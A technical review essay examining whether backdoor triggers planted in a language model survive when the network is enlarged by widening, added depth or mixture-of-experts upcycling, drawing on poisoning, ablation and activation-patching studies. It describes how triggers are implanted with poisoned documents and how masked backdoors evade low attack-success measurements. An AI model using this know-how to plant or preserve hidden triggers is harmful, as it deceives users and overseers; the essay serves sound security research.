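# Network growth operators and implanted triggers: how widening, added depth and expert upcycling should affect inherited behaviour

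## Growing a trained network and planting a trigger in it

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit the training data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in training. A developer who wants a larger network can train one from random weights, or can use a growth operator, a rule that converts a smaller network's checkpoint into starting weights for the larger one, and continue training from there. The trained network before enlargement is the parent model, the enlarged network is the grown model, and step zero is the moment after enlargement and before further training.

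Developers usually grow a trained network to avoid training a larger one from scratch. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced two growth operators for image classifiers because training every new design from scratch could take as long as a month. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (Unlu, 2026) gives much the same reason for growing language models, since a developer who wants several sizes otherwise needs a full training run for each. Both papers examine whether the grown model performs well sooner. Neither covers which of the parent's learned behaviours the grown model inherits, which is the question here.

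Most behaviours are hard to trace through an enlargement. For example, the parent learned subject–verb agreement from more sentences than anyone could list, and the grown model will train on many more. If the grown model gets its verbs right a week later, it may have inherited the skill or learned it again.

A planted trigger avoids that problem. A trigger is a rare input pattern that a model has learned to answer with a fixed, unusual behaviour; security researchers call the planted association a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted one in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters by adding poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger string, then random tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The trained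 models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to produce this behaviour, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

The experimenter therefore knows exactly which documents the behaviour came from. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger string, so further training on clean text can weaken the response but does not teach it again. The behaviour can also be counted. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, and measured the share of triggered generations that switched, called the attack success rate (ASR). They also measured how often the models stayed in English without the trigger, and how often they did so after a string that resembled it. These two controls are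 especially important for grown models, because a network damaged so badly by enlargement that it always wrote German would have an ASR of 100%.

No published experiment appears to have tracked a planted trigger as its network was enlarged. Claims about triggers in grown models are therefore mostly derived from how each operator initializes its new weights.

### The parts that growth operators change

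The models at issue are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block computes corrections and adds them to the vectors, so a running sum travels from the bottom of the stack to the top. Researchers call it the residual stream. With h for the vectors in the stream, one block of the common modern type performs two additions:

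h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

Norm stands for normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. Attention moves information between positions in the text. It computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. The product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much each position's value contributes to the result. Each block does this in several heads in parallel, and an output projection combines their results. The feed-forward layer works on each position alone. One matrix maps the vector to a longer list of hidden units, a nonlinear function acts on them, and another matrix maps back to the model's width. After the last block, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

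Unlu's parent model is conveniently small, with six blocks, a width of 256, eight attention heads and about 8.5 million parameters. The grown models double the width to 512 and keep the six blocks.

A model of this kind is dense, meaning every token passes through all the weights of every block. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the feed-forward layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small layer, called the router, that scores the experts for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, so two tokens in the same sentence can go through different weights. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the outputs of the experts that ran.

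There are three families of growth operator:

- Width operators add units to existing layers, usually by copying trained ones and scaling their outgoing weights down to compensate; *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) copies whole attention heads in this way.
- Depth operators add blocks, either repeats of trained ones (depth up-scaling) or new blocks that at first do nothing, as in *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026), where zeros in a new block's output matrices let the residual stream through untouched.
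- Upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture of experts, usually by copying its feed-forward layers into experts and adding a router, and *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) distinguishes it from growing a model that already has experts.

### Why a low ASR settles so little

After growth, and perhaps some further training, the experimenter counts the planted responses again. Four outcomes are worth telling apart.

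| Outcome | What has happened | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | The grown model answers the trigger as the parent did | ASR lies within a margin of the parent's, fixed in advance |
| Diluted | The parameters that carry the trigger are still there but supply a smaller share of the output, or act on only some routes | ASR recovers without any training once the experimenter scales their contribution back up or forces tokens onto the right route |
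| Masked | The response is absent, but its basis survives | Brief retraining on triggered examples restores it much sooner than in a model that never had it |
| Overwritten | Changes to those parameters have destroyed the response | Retraining takes as long as in a model that never had it |

The margin in the first row cannot be much smaller than three percentage points with this design. If the true ASR is 95%, two independent counts on 1,000 prompts each can differ by two points through sampling alone.

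ASR cannot distinguish between the other three rows, since an ASR of 2% is compatible with all of them. The dilution test has to come first, because a diluted trigger would presumably also return quickly on retraining and so be mistaken for a masked one. This test requires some idea of which parameters carry the trigger. The retraining test does not, but its control must be a grown model of the same size, made by the same operator from a parent that was never trained on the poisoned data. The small parent is not a suitable control because a larger network may learn any trigger faster or slower than a small one.

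In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) showed that a low ASR can be badly misleading. They took image classifiers in which published defences had brought the ASR close to zero and briefly retuned them on a small dataset with a few triggered images. This restored the backdoor, but the same retuning left the ASR low in classifiers that had never had it. By the definitions above, those defences had masked the trigger.

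Language models show the same gap between behaviour and internal representations. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that lacked half of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules began to drift only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

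Published head starts in relearning a lost skill vary widely. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), chess-trained models that had never had a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had once had it and lost it. For subject–verb agreement in web-text models of 300 million parameters, the ratio ranged from 2.7 down to 0.8, where a ratio below one means no head start. *Lost but not erased* (2026) found that speech models that had switched from one language to another relearned the lost language in 14.3% fewer steps (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%) than models without early exposure to it. That is a real trace, but an experiment with two or three training runs per condition could easily miss one of that size. Whether a skill is judged "masked" or "overwritten" therefore depends partly on the experiment's statistical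 power. An experimenter should decide beforehand how large a head start would count as relearning "quickly", and should run enough repeats to detect it.

The choice of retraining data also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) trained language models to stop producing certain keywords, then fine-tuned them on harmless text. In one condition, text on the same topic did not restore any of the keywords even after many steps, while text with a similar sentence structure restored them after a few updates. A failed attempt at recovery may therefore only mean that the experimenter used the wrong examples, which is a good reason to retrain on the trigger itself.

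### Exact preservation copies the trigger

Chen and colleagues built their operators around a condition that makes step zero easy to analyse. Write f(x; θ) for the parent's output on input x with weights θ, and g(x; θ′) for the grown model's output with its larger set of weights θ′. The operator is function-preserving if

f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for all x.

*Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (Painter, 2024) uses the same definition for a wider class of operators, including ones for networks with residual connections.

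An exactly preserving operator keeps the model's output the same for all x. In a language model, x is the prompt together with whatever the model has written so far, and the output is the probability of each next token. The probability of a complete response is the product of its token probabilities, so the parent and the grown model also give every complete response the same probability. Let B be the set of responses that count as the planted behaviour, and P_x(B) the probability that the parent's response to prompt x falls in B. The ASR is the mean of P_x(B) over triggered prompts. Every term of that mean is the same for the grown model, so its ASR at step zero equals the parent's.

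The trigger's location in the network makes no difference. It could depend on a single hidden unit or on small contributions from every layer, and the developer who enlarges the model need not know that it exists. Chen and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that the larger network performs as well as the original from the start, and the same guarantee covers unwanted behaviour.

For the equality to hold, both models must sample their responses in the same way, at the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of token is), and with any random training devices such as dropout switched off. Computers also round, so the results will match only up to small numerical error. But if the ASR falls by ten points at step zero after an experimenter applies a supposedly exact operator, the cause is more likely a bug in the code than a property of the trigger.

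### Approximate preservation

Many growth operators do not exactly preserve the parent's function, some of them deliberately. Two identical copies of a unit may receive identical updates forever and never learn different things, so Chen and colleagues advise adding a little noise to the copies when nothing else in training would separate them. This is generally called symmetry breaking, and the grown model then only approximates the parent's function.

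A guarantee about the ASR survives, in weaker form. For a triggered prompt x, let P_x and Q_x be the distributions over complete responses of the parent and the grown model. Their total-variation distance, TV(P_x, Q_x), is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of responses. The planted behaviour B is one such set, so the gap on B can be no larger. Averaging over triggered prompts, and then applying Pinsker's inequality, gives

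|ASR(grown) − ASR(parent)| ≤ mean TV(P_x, Q_x) ≤ mean √(KL(P_x ‖ Q_x) / 2).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, given here in nats (natural-logarithm units). It is convenient because developers often compute it anyway. For example, Unlu reports the divergence between the parent and the grown model at step zero.

Unlu's figure is an average per token, but the bound needs the divergence for the whole response, which is the sum of the per-token divergences along responses generated by the parent. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.1 over a response of 100 tokens, and √(0.1/2) is about 0.22, so the ASR could in principle move by 22 points. If the first 20 tokens are enough to decide whether the model has switched to German, only those count, and the limit drops to 10 points. These are worst cases, and the actual change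 may well be far smaller, but the bound alone does not guarantee that.

The larger problem is which prompts go into the average. Preservation checks normally run on ordinary validation text (Unlu's do), and ordinary text contains next to no triggers. Suppose that triggered prompts make up a fraction q of the test mix and that the mean total-variation distance over the whole mix is ε. Then

ε = (1 − q) × (mean distance on ordinary prompts) + q × (mean distance on triggered prompts).

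The first term cannot be negative, so the mean distance on triggered prompts and the change in ASR are both at most ε/q. If ε = 0.001, which looks like excellent preservation, and one prompt in ten thousand is triggered (q = 0.0001), the bound is 10. Total-variation distance never exceeds 1, so this bound doesn't rule out any change in ASR, however large.

Even if the enlargement destroyed the trigger completely and the two models disagreed totally on every triggered prompt, those prompts would add only 0.0001 to the average discrepancy, a tenth of what the check allows. To guarantee that the ASR moves by no more than five points, the developer would need ε below 0.000005 on this mix. A validation set with no triggered prompts gives no guarantee.

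A near-perfect score on ordinary text is no evidence of whether the trigger survived. Someone who knows the trigger can measure on triggered prompts, where q is 1 and the bound is as tight as ε, but a developer who unknowingly inherited a poisoned parent cannot.

### The same function with different gradients

Even if growing a network preserves its function exactly, the match is guaranteed only until training resumes. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss (the model's error on the training data) varies with that weight. The gradient depends on both the function and how the weights express it. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the many ways to change a network's weights without changing its outputs, and note that training from two such versions can follow different paths.

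Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, gives an example from attention. Attention scores depend only on the product of queries and keys, so multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c changes no output. But this rescaling divides the gradients of the query weights by c and multiplies those of the key weights by c.

Two pairs of weights that give the same score can give different scores after one training step. Suppose the score is the product of a query weight and a key weight, and the loss rises by one unit per unit of score. If both weights are 1, each has a gradient of 1, and a step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 takes both weights to 0.9 and the score to 0.81. If the weights are 2 and 0.5, the score is still 1, but the gradients are 0.5 and 2, so the step takes the weights to 1.95 and 0.3 and the score to 0.585. Adam, an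 optimizer widely used for language models, adjusts for the size of gradients, which would shrink the difference without removing it. Its first step moves each weight by about 0.1, which gives a score of 0.81 from the first pair and 0.76 from the second.

Painter compares three growth operators that widen a layer without changing the network's function: copying existing units and dividing their outgoing weights, adding units whose incoming or outgoing weights are zero so that they contribute nothing, and adding pairs of units that cancel each other out. All three would give the same ASR at step zero, but the optimizer would start from different weights in each case. If a single unit carries the trigger, it would have different neighbours and possibly different outgoing weights under each operator.

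Unlu's experiments show that such differences can matter within 128 training steps. They compared a grown model made of exact copies with one that held the parent in one slice of its width and left the rest dormant. Both reproduced the parent almost perfectly at step zero. Under training with a fixed data order and no dropout, the model with the dormant slice reached a lower loss, by an average of 0.031 per step in the clearest case. With shuffled data and dropout, the model made of exact copies kept a lower loss, by less than 0.001 in the matching case. The two models also inherited different optimizer states, so the weights may not be the only cause. The evidence comes from one small architecture, two random seeds and a dataset of simple stories. Unlu measured ordinary loss and planted no trigger, but if grown models with the same initial loss can diverge that soon, those with the same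 initial ASR can too.

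## Where a planted trigger is stored in a language model

An operator that exactly preserves the parent's function also preserves a trigger wherever it is stored, so location does not affect the ASR at step zero. Location matters once an operator changes the function or training resumes. An operator that alters only the feed-forward layers directly changes only what those layers compute, but attention heads in later layers then receive altered inputs. A trigger that relies on a few heads can also be damaged in different ways than one spread over thousands of hidden units. Predicting how growth affects a trigger therefore requires some idea of which components carry it in the parent.

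### Detecting, carrying and responding

To respond to a trigger, a model must detect the trigger tokens, carry that signal forward, and produce the planted response. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) gives good evidence that different components carry out these steps. The paper studies Gaperon, a family of English–French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. After one three-word Latin phrase, the models continue English text in French, and after another they continue it in German, with an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 99%.

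Antoun and colleagues summarize an earlier analysis of the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model. Attention heads in the early layers gather information about the three trigger words at the position of the last word. The residual stream carries this information to later layers in a form that ordinary probes for language do not detect. The feed-forward layer of the last block then uses it to raise the probabilities of French words.

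A model needs few dedicated weights to carry the signal to later blocks. Each block adds to the residual stream, so a vector written early is still present many blocks later unless something cancels it. The blocks in between can distort the signal, but they don't have to do anything to preserve it.

Antoun and colleagues then looked for smaller parts of this mechanism with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They checked whether each feature was active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or pretraining text, whether removing features stopped the language switch, and whether adding one caused it. Many features in the attention and feed-forward outputs detected triggered prompts very well, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Features in the residual stream gave much more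 control over it.

Even there, a feature's detection score was a poor guide to how well it could control the model's behaviour. At layer 15 of the 8B model, with the researchers' default type of autoencoder trained on the ordinary pretraining mix, the best French and German features had the same F1 score of 0.946 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Adding a French feature made the model continue as many as 95% of untriggered prompts in French, while the best result for German was 7%. With the same autoencoders, removing the candidate features lowered the rate of language switching by up to 38 percentage points for French and 2 for German. The researchers suspect that German is harder to steer because it made up less than 1% of the training data.

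In a growth experiment, a detector feature that survives enlargement is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour survived. It could still help explain a low ASR. If the grown model's internal vectors still separate real triggers from fake ones, the failure probably occurs later, when the model carries the signal forward or produces the response.

How a model detects a trigger also depends on the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with triggers that range from the single token "pls" to prompts written in Gen-Z slang. In some models the trigger is a prompt about a particular famous person, with no added string. A model could detect "pls" from the token's embedding (its starting vector), but it has to combine many words to detect a style or a topic.

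A model can also respond to inexact versions of its trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the planted behaviour still appeared when trigger words were altered or when triggers were moved to other positions in the prompt. Testing a grown model only on the exact trigger could therefore miss a change in what sets off the behaviour.

### Triggers that share heads with ordinary language

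Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, located the Gaperon triggers in models of 1B, 8B and 24B parameters by activation patching. They ran a model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, a Latin phrase with the same number of tokens as the real one. They then replaced one component's output with the output it gives after the real trigger, and measured the effect on y, the first token of the French or German continuation:

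Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, one component patched) − log p(y | fake trigger).

A large Δ means the component carries information about whether the trigger was real. Lasnier and colleagues used 1,000 English passages and ten fake triggers per language so that the quirks of individual phrases would average out.

Patching whole layers showed that the trigger representation forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the model's depth. It usually ends up at the last trigger token, but in the 1B model the German trigger's representation first appeared at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12.

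It is unclear how this range carries over to a much smaller parent. In the 24B model the representation formed within the first four to seven layers, and Lasnier and colleagues suggest that detection may occupy the earliest few layers however deep the model is. For a parent with six blocks, like Unlu's, 25% of depth is one and a half blocks, but four to seven layers would be most or all of the network. An experiment on a small parent therefore has to include its own test of where detection happens.

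Lasnier and colleagues also patched individual heads and ranked them by Δ. To find the heads that normally serve the output language, they repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing passages in the target language with passages in English. They then compared the top ten heads from each ranking using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Across models and languages, the index for a trigger and its own language ran from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random lists would give an index below 0.01. Many of the same heads also served Italian and Spanish, which have no planted trigger, so the trigger did not create them.

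In the 8B model, most of the trigger heads are in the upper third of the network, well above the layers where the trigger representation forms. They therefore seem to help carry the signal or produce the response. If so, training the grown model on clean text may preserve part of the trigger mechanism. Training on French text reinforces heads that help the model write French, and the French trigger uses some of those heads. The components that detect the trigger are not reinforced in this way, because clean text almost never contains the Latin phrase.

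This suggests that after growth, a French trigger should last longer if the further training data includes French than if it is all English. Nobody appears to have tested this. The effect might also go the other way, because training on French could change how the shared heads represent French, so that the old trigger signal no longer matches.

Shared use is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a head can carry a signal without being essential to it. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the overlapping heads, the models became clearly worse at predicting German text, with and without the trigger, but the 8B and 24B models were almost unaffected on French. They attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models redundant pathways for processing French. If so, a French trigger could keep working when heads that a German trigger needs are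 damaged.

These findings cover only one model family and a response that the models could already produce. A trigger that produces gibberish, like the one Souly and colleagues planted, may have few existing circuits to reuse. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

### Feed-forward layers or attention heads?

Earlier work attributed planted triggers mainly to feed-forward layers. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, trained toy transformers with three layers and 338,000 parameters on sequences of positive, negative and sometimes neutral words. A trigger word made the sequence turn from positive to negative. They used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over prompts without the trigger. Ablating any one of the three feed-forward layers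 removed the planted response completely.

Ablating the attention layers had less consistent effects. Ablating the first broke the model's output altogether, while ablating the second strengthened the planted response. Ablating the third weakened the response in one toy model but strengthened it in another. Lamparth and Reuel conclude that the trigger requires attention heads, but that these can stay as they were in the benign model. The changes that matter are in the feed-forward layers and the embedding of the trigger word.

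They repeated the ablations on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, after fine-tuning it to write toxic text in response to a three-word phrase. This trigger was weak, with an ASR of 29%. Ablating the feed-forward layer of block 2, 3 or 4 lowered the ASR to between 13% and 19%, and ablating those of blocks 2 and 3 together lowered it to 12%. Ablating any single attention layer from block 2 to block 8 left the ASR between 23% and 29%. Removing either layer of the first block made the text incoherent, but no other single layer was indispensable.

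Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found a much larger role for attention in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made one attention head at a time spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, so it could no longer select particular ones. In the layers that mattered most, this cut the attack success rate of the original trigger by 39.8% to 43.2%, depending on the head. For a trigger they added later, the range was 38.2% to 60.2%.

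These percentages don't measure how much of the trigger each head stores. In a second backdoored model, disabling a single head in layer 5 or 11 cut the ASR by an average of 97%, and dozens of heads cannot each store 97% of a trigger. More likely, the heads work in series, or disabling one disturbs everything downstream. Some of the damage is probably nonspecific, since disabling heads in less important layers of the same model still cut the ASR by 19% to 28%.

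The two sets of findings conflict less than they first appear to. Lamparth and Reuel were partly asking which weights must change for a model to learn a trigger, while Lin and colleagues asked which components a trained model needs to respond to it. An attention head can be essential to the response even if its weights did not change when the trigger was planted. The Gaperon circuit also needs both attention heads, which gather the trigger words, and a feed-forward layer, which produces the French.

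Replacing a whole attention layer's output with its average in GPT-2 Medium did less damage than spreading one head's attention evenly in Qwen. Trigger length doesn't explain the difference, since both triggers were short phrases. The models differ in size, and the weak GPT-2 trigger may have worked differently from the Qwen trigger, whose attack success rate was near 100%. The two ablations also disturb a model in different ways. Nobody has run both on one trigger in one model, so the cause is unknown.

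Where a trigger is stored also depends on training. When Lamparth and Reuel froze a single feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Medium during the poisoned fine-tuning, the ASR fell to between 12% and 14%, whether they froze layer 2, 13, 16 or 22, although ablation after normal fine-tuning had shown no significant role for layers beyond the eighth. Freezing a layer changes the solution that training reaches, so it doesn't show where the trigger would otherwise have been stored.

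A trigger's critical layers can move during further training. After Lin and colleagues trained two new triggers into the Qwen model, the critical layer for the original trigger shifted from layer 18 to layer 4, which was also the critical layer for the new triggers. Disabling one head in layer 4 cut the response by 93.6% on average. But this training also made the new triggers' internal representations more similar and taught the model a new response, which the original trigger then tended to produce as well, so the result is poor evidence that clean training would move a trigger. It does show that a trigger's location in the parent model may no longer hold after further training, so an experimenter should locate the trigger again after growth and any training that follows.

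### Triggers in mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a trigger could depend on only a few experts. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BADMOE*, using backdoored versions of Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE. In each model, they either restored the clean weights of two targeted experts or set those experts' outputs to zero.

| Intervention | Triggered prompts that produced the planted response |
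|---|---|
| None | 196 to 199 of 200 |
| Restore or zero the targeted experts | 0 of 200 in every model |
| Do the same to an equal number of other experts | 196 to 199 of 200 |

The targeted experts were therefore necessary for the planted response but not sufficient to produce it. When Wang and colleagues forced 200 clean prompts through these experts, none produced the response in any model.

This clean separation is weak evidence about upcycling, because Wang and colleagues deliberately placed the trigger in chosen experts. If a developer instead copies a poisoned dense model's feed-forward layers into experts, every copy starts with whatever part of the trigger those layers hold. Disabling one or two copies should then leave the others able to do the same job.

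### Three storage patterns

These results suggest three simplified patterns for predicting how an operator affects a trigger. Each pattern describes part of the mechanism, so detection and response can follow different patterns in the same trigger.

Two of them concern the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. Let aⱼ be the change in unit j's activation when the real trigger replaces a fake one, and let vⱼ be the vector that the unit writes to the residual stream per unit of activation. Let r be the direction in the stream that most increases the probability of the planted response. To a first approximation, unit j contributes

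cⱼ = aⱼ (vⱼ · r),

and the effective number of contributing units is

N = (Σ|cⱼ|)² / Σcⱼ².

N is 1 if one unit produces the whole effect, and 1,000 if 1,000 units contribute equally. A single dominant unit keeps N low even when many others contribute. For example, if one unit produces half the effect and 500 others share the rest equally, N is about 4.

If a trigger is concentrated in a few feed-forward units, N is small, and what happens to the trigger depends on what the operator does to those units. The closest evidence for such concentration is from Lamparth and Reuel, who replaced a whole feed-forward layer in their simpler toy model with a matrix that acts along a single direction and kept the planted response at full strength. This does not prove that only a few units store the trigger, because many units can write along one direction. Concentration in a few units is therefore best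 treated as a limiting case.

**Spread over many feed-forward units.** Here N is large, and losing any one unit changes little. GPT-2 Medium is the better example because its trigger survived, though weakened, when any single feed-forward layer after the first was removed. Replacing the layers in blocks 2 and 3 with matrices that each act along two directions brought the attack success rate (ASR) back only from 12% to 19%, so the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium was more complex than in the toy model.

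**A trigger depends on attention heads** if the response fails when particular heads stop selecting the trigger tokens, whatever the feed-forward layers contain. The Qwen ablations are the main causal evidence for this pattern. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in backdoored models, the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention put far more weight on trigger tokens than on other tokens. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that triggered text makes the attention patterns of certain heads unusually similar. Both findings are correlational, and the Gaperon results show that a component can easily respond to a trigger without controlling the behaviour. An experimenter therefore has to disable the heads and count how often the triggered response still occurs before assigning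 a trigger to this pattern.

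## Widening layers by copying units

Net2WiderNet, the width operator that Chen and colleagues introduced, widens a layer from n hidden units to q in three steps:

1. It assigns every unit in the larger layer a source in the old one, using a mapping g. The first n units keep their places, so g(j) = j. For each of the other q − n units, the operator picks an old unit at random, and it may pick the same one several times.
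2. It gives unit j the incoming weights of old unit g(j), so the two have the same activation on every input.
3. It gives unit j the outgoing weights of old unit g(j), divided by the number of units that now share this source.

With W for the parent's weights and U for the grown model's, the weights from input k to unit j and from unit j to output o are

U_in(k, j) = W_in(k, g(j))

U_out(j, o) = W_out(g(j), o) / r(j),

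where r(j) is the number of units whose source is g(j), including the original. If r is 2, the next layer receives two equal activations at half the weight, and they add up to the original contribution.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this by copying the second hidden unit of a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. They label the weights with letters, but this version uses numbers to make the result easy to check. The first hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂ and the second computes 2x₁ + x₂. Both are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. Their output weights are 3 and 4, respectively.

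| | Parent | Grown model |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights | 3, 4 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Activations for input (2, 1) | 1, 5 | 1, 5, 5 |
| Output for input (2, 1) | 3 + 20 = 23 | 3 + 10 + 10 = 23 |
| Activations for input (1, 2) | 0, 4 | 0, 4, 4 |
| Output for input (1, 2) | 0 + 16 = 16 | 0 + 8 + 8 = 16 |

Without the division, the output for (2, 1) would be 43.

Any other parameter that acts on individual units has to follow the same mapping. Chen and colleagues give the example of batch normalization, which multiplies each unit by a learned scale. A new unit with the incoming weights of one old unit and the scale of another would match neither. Gated feed-forward layers, which Unlu uses, raise the same issue in language models because each hidden unit is the product of two projections of the input. The operator must copy both projections from the same old unit.

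Chen and colleagues tested the operator in 2015 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The parent network was a version of the Inception image classifier with its channels (the convolutional equivalent of units) cut to √0.3, or about 55%, of the usual number. Most layers therefore had 30% of their usual parameters. They widened this network to standard size and compared it with two others of that size, one whose extra width was filled with random weights and one trained from scratch. The network with copied units learned fastest. It came close to its final validation accuracy after about 3 million training steps, about 2 million fewer than the network trained from scratch. The final accuracy was the same.

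That result is weak evidence about inheritance, since a network can learn to classify photographs from the training data whether or not it inherited the skill. Chen and colleagues recommend starting the grown network at about a tenth of the parent's initial learning rate, which would probably also slow the forgetting of a trigger. Comparing the grown network with a control trained at the full rate would therefore mix the effect of widening with that of the learning rate.

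### Padding with zeros or random weights

A developer can also widen a layer without copying anything. If the new units have incoming weights U_in and outgoing weights U_out, and φ is the nonlinear function, the next layer receives

W_out φ(W_in x) + U_out φ(U_in x).

The first term comes from the parent network. Random padding makes the second term nonzero on almost every input, so it changes the output on both ordinary and triggered prompts. Painter describes an earlier method, Network Morphism, that removes the second term by setting one of the two new matrices to zero.

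Setting the new units' outgoing weights to zero preserves the function for any φ and any incoming weights. Setting their incoming weights to zero preserves it only if φ(0) = 0, which is true of ReLU but not of the sigmoid function. Setting both to zero also preserves the function, but if φ(0) = 0, gradient descent can never train the new units. The gradient of the outgoing weights is proportional to the units' activations, and the gradient of the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weights, so both gradients stay at zero.

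An experiment should treat copying, zero padding and random padding as separate conditions. Unlike copying, padding with zero outgoing weights doesn't duplicate the units that carry the trigger or divide their outgoing weights, so the first training step changes these units just as it would in the parent.

Some recent padding methods are deliberately inexact. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* tests shrink-zero-perturb, which multiplies the inherited weights by 0.4, fills the added space with zeros and then adds noise. In language models of up to 610 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the method consistently gave a lower loss than Net2Net. Even its less successful variants returned to the parent's loss within a few steps.

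A planted trigger would probably not recover as quickly, because training on clean text could repair it only through components it shares with ordinary language. The Gaperon triggers do share such components.

Shrinking the weights could initially do severe damage to a trigger that depends on attention. Multiplying both the query and the key weights by 0.4 multiplies every attention score by 0.16. If a head scores a trigger token 5 points above another token, the trigger token gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much attention weight. Shrinking reduces the difference to 0.8 and the ratio to about 2.2. If the ASR fell for this reason alone, the trigger would be diluted, because scaling the weights back up would restore the ASR.

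### What transformers add

Widening the hidden part of one feed-forward layer changes only that layer's matrices, but widening the residual stream changes nearly every matrix in the model, because every block reads from the stream and adds to it. The matrices for the residual stream must all use the same mapping g, or one block could add its correction for one coordinate to a copy of a different coordinate.

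Normalization adds a further condition. RMSNorm, a common form, divides each vector by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared coordinate. Copying every coordinate the same number of times leaves the RMS unchanged. For example, (3, 1) has a mean square of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and (3, 1, 3, 1) has a mean square of 20/4 = 5.

Copying only some coordinates usually changes the RMS. If the operator copies only the second coordinate of (3, 1), the vector becomes (3, 1, 1), with a mean square of 11/3. The RMS falls from 2.24 to 1.91, so after normalization every coordinate is 17% larger than it was in the parent. If it copies only the first, the vector becomes (3, 3, 1), with a mean square of 19/3, and the normalized coordinates are 11% smaller. The error depends on the vector, so no fixed correction works for every token. Copying can therefore preserve the parent's function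 exactly when it doubles or triples the stream's width, but generally only approximately when it increases the width by 50%.

Padding the stream with zeros also changes the RMS, but by a predictable factor. The mean square of (3, 1, 0, 0) is 2.5, half the original, and doubling the width with zeros halves the mean square of any other vector too. Unlu's model with a dormant slice uses this fact. When the width grows by a factor m, the operator multiplies what the layers write to the stream by √m and divides what they read from it by √m. With m = 2, the padded vector is √2 × (3, 1, 0, 0), whose mean square is again 5.

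An operator can widen attention by adding heads or by widening each head. Unlu adds heads and keeps their size fixed. A copied head computes the same attention pattern and values as the original, so the operator only has to divide the original head's output-projection weights among the copies. In *μpscaling Small Models*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead keep twelve heads in their GPT-2 experiment and widen each from 160 to 320 dimensions.

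Duplicating every coordinate of a query and a key doubles their dot product. Standard attention divides this product by the square root of the head's dimension, which grows by a factor of only √2, so every score becomes √2 times as large. If a trigger token scored 4 points higher than another token, the gap would grow to about 5.7 points, and the ratio of their attention weights would rise from about 55 to 286. An operator that widens heads has to correct for this, or the heads that detect the trigger will focus more sharply than they did in the parent.

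The output layer can also cause an easily missed error. Many models use one matrix both to convert tokens into vectors and to convert the final vectors into scores for the next token, but exact copying needs different scaling for each use. Unlu gives the grown model two separate matrices. In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) widen English models before training them on other languages. They keep one matrix and rescale the output scores whenever the model runs.

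If a developer doubled the width and forgot this correction, all the output scores would double, which has the same effect as halving the sampling temperature. With only two possible tokens, a 60% probability for the one that starts the planted response would rise to 69%. The ASR could then change at step zero even though every hidden layer was a perfect copy. Always choosing the most probable token would hide the mistake, because doubling the scores doesn't change their order.

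### Width operators since 2022

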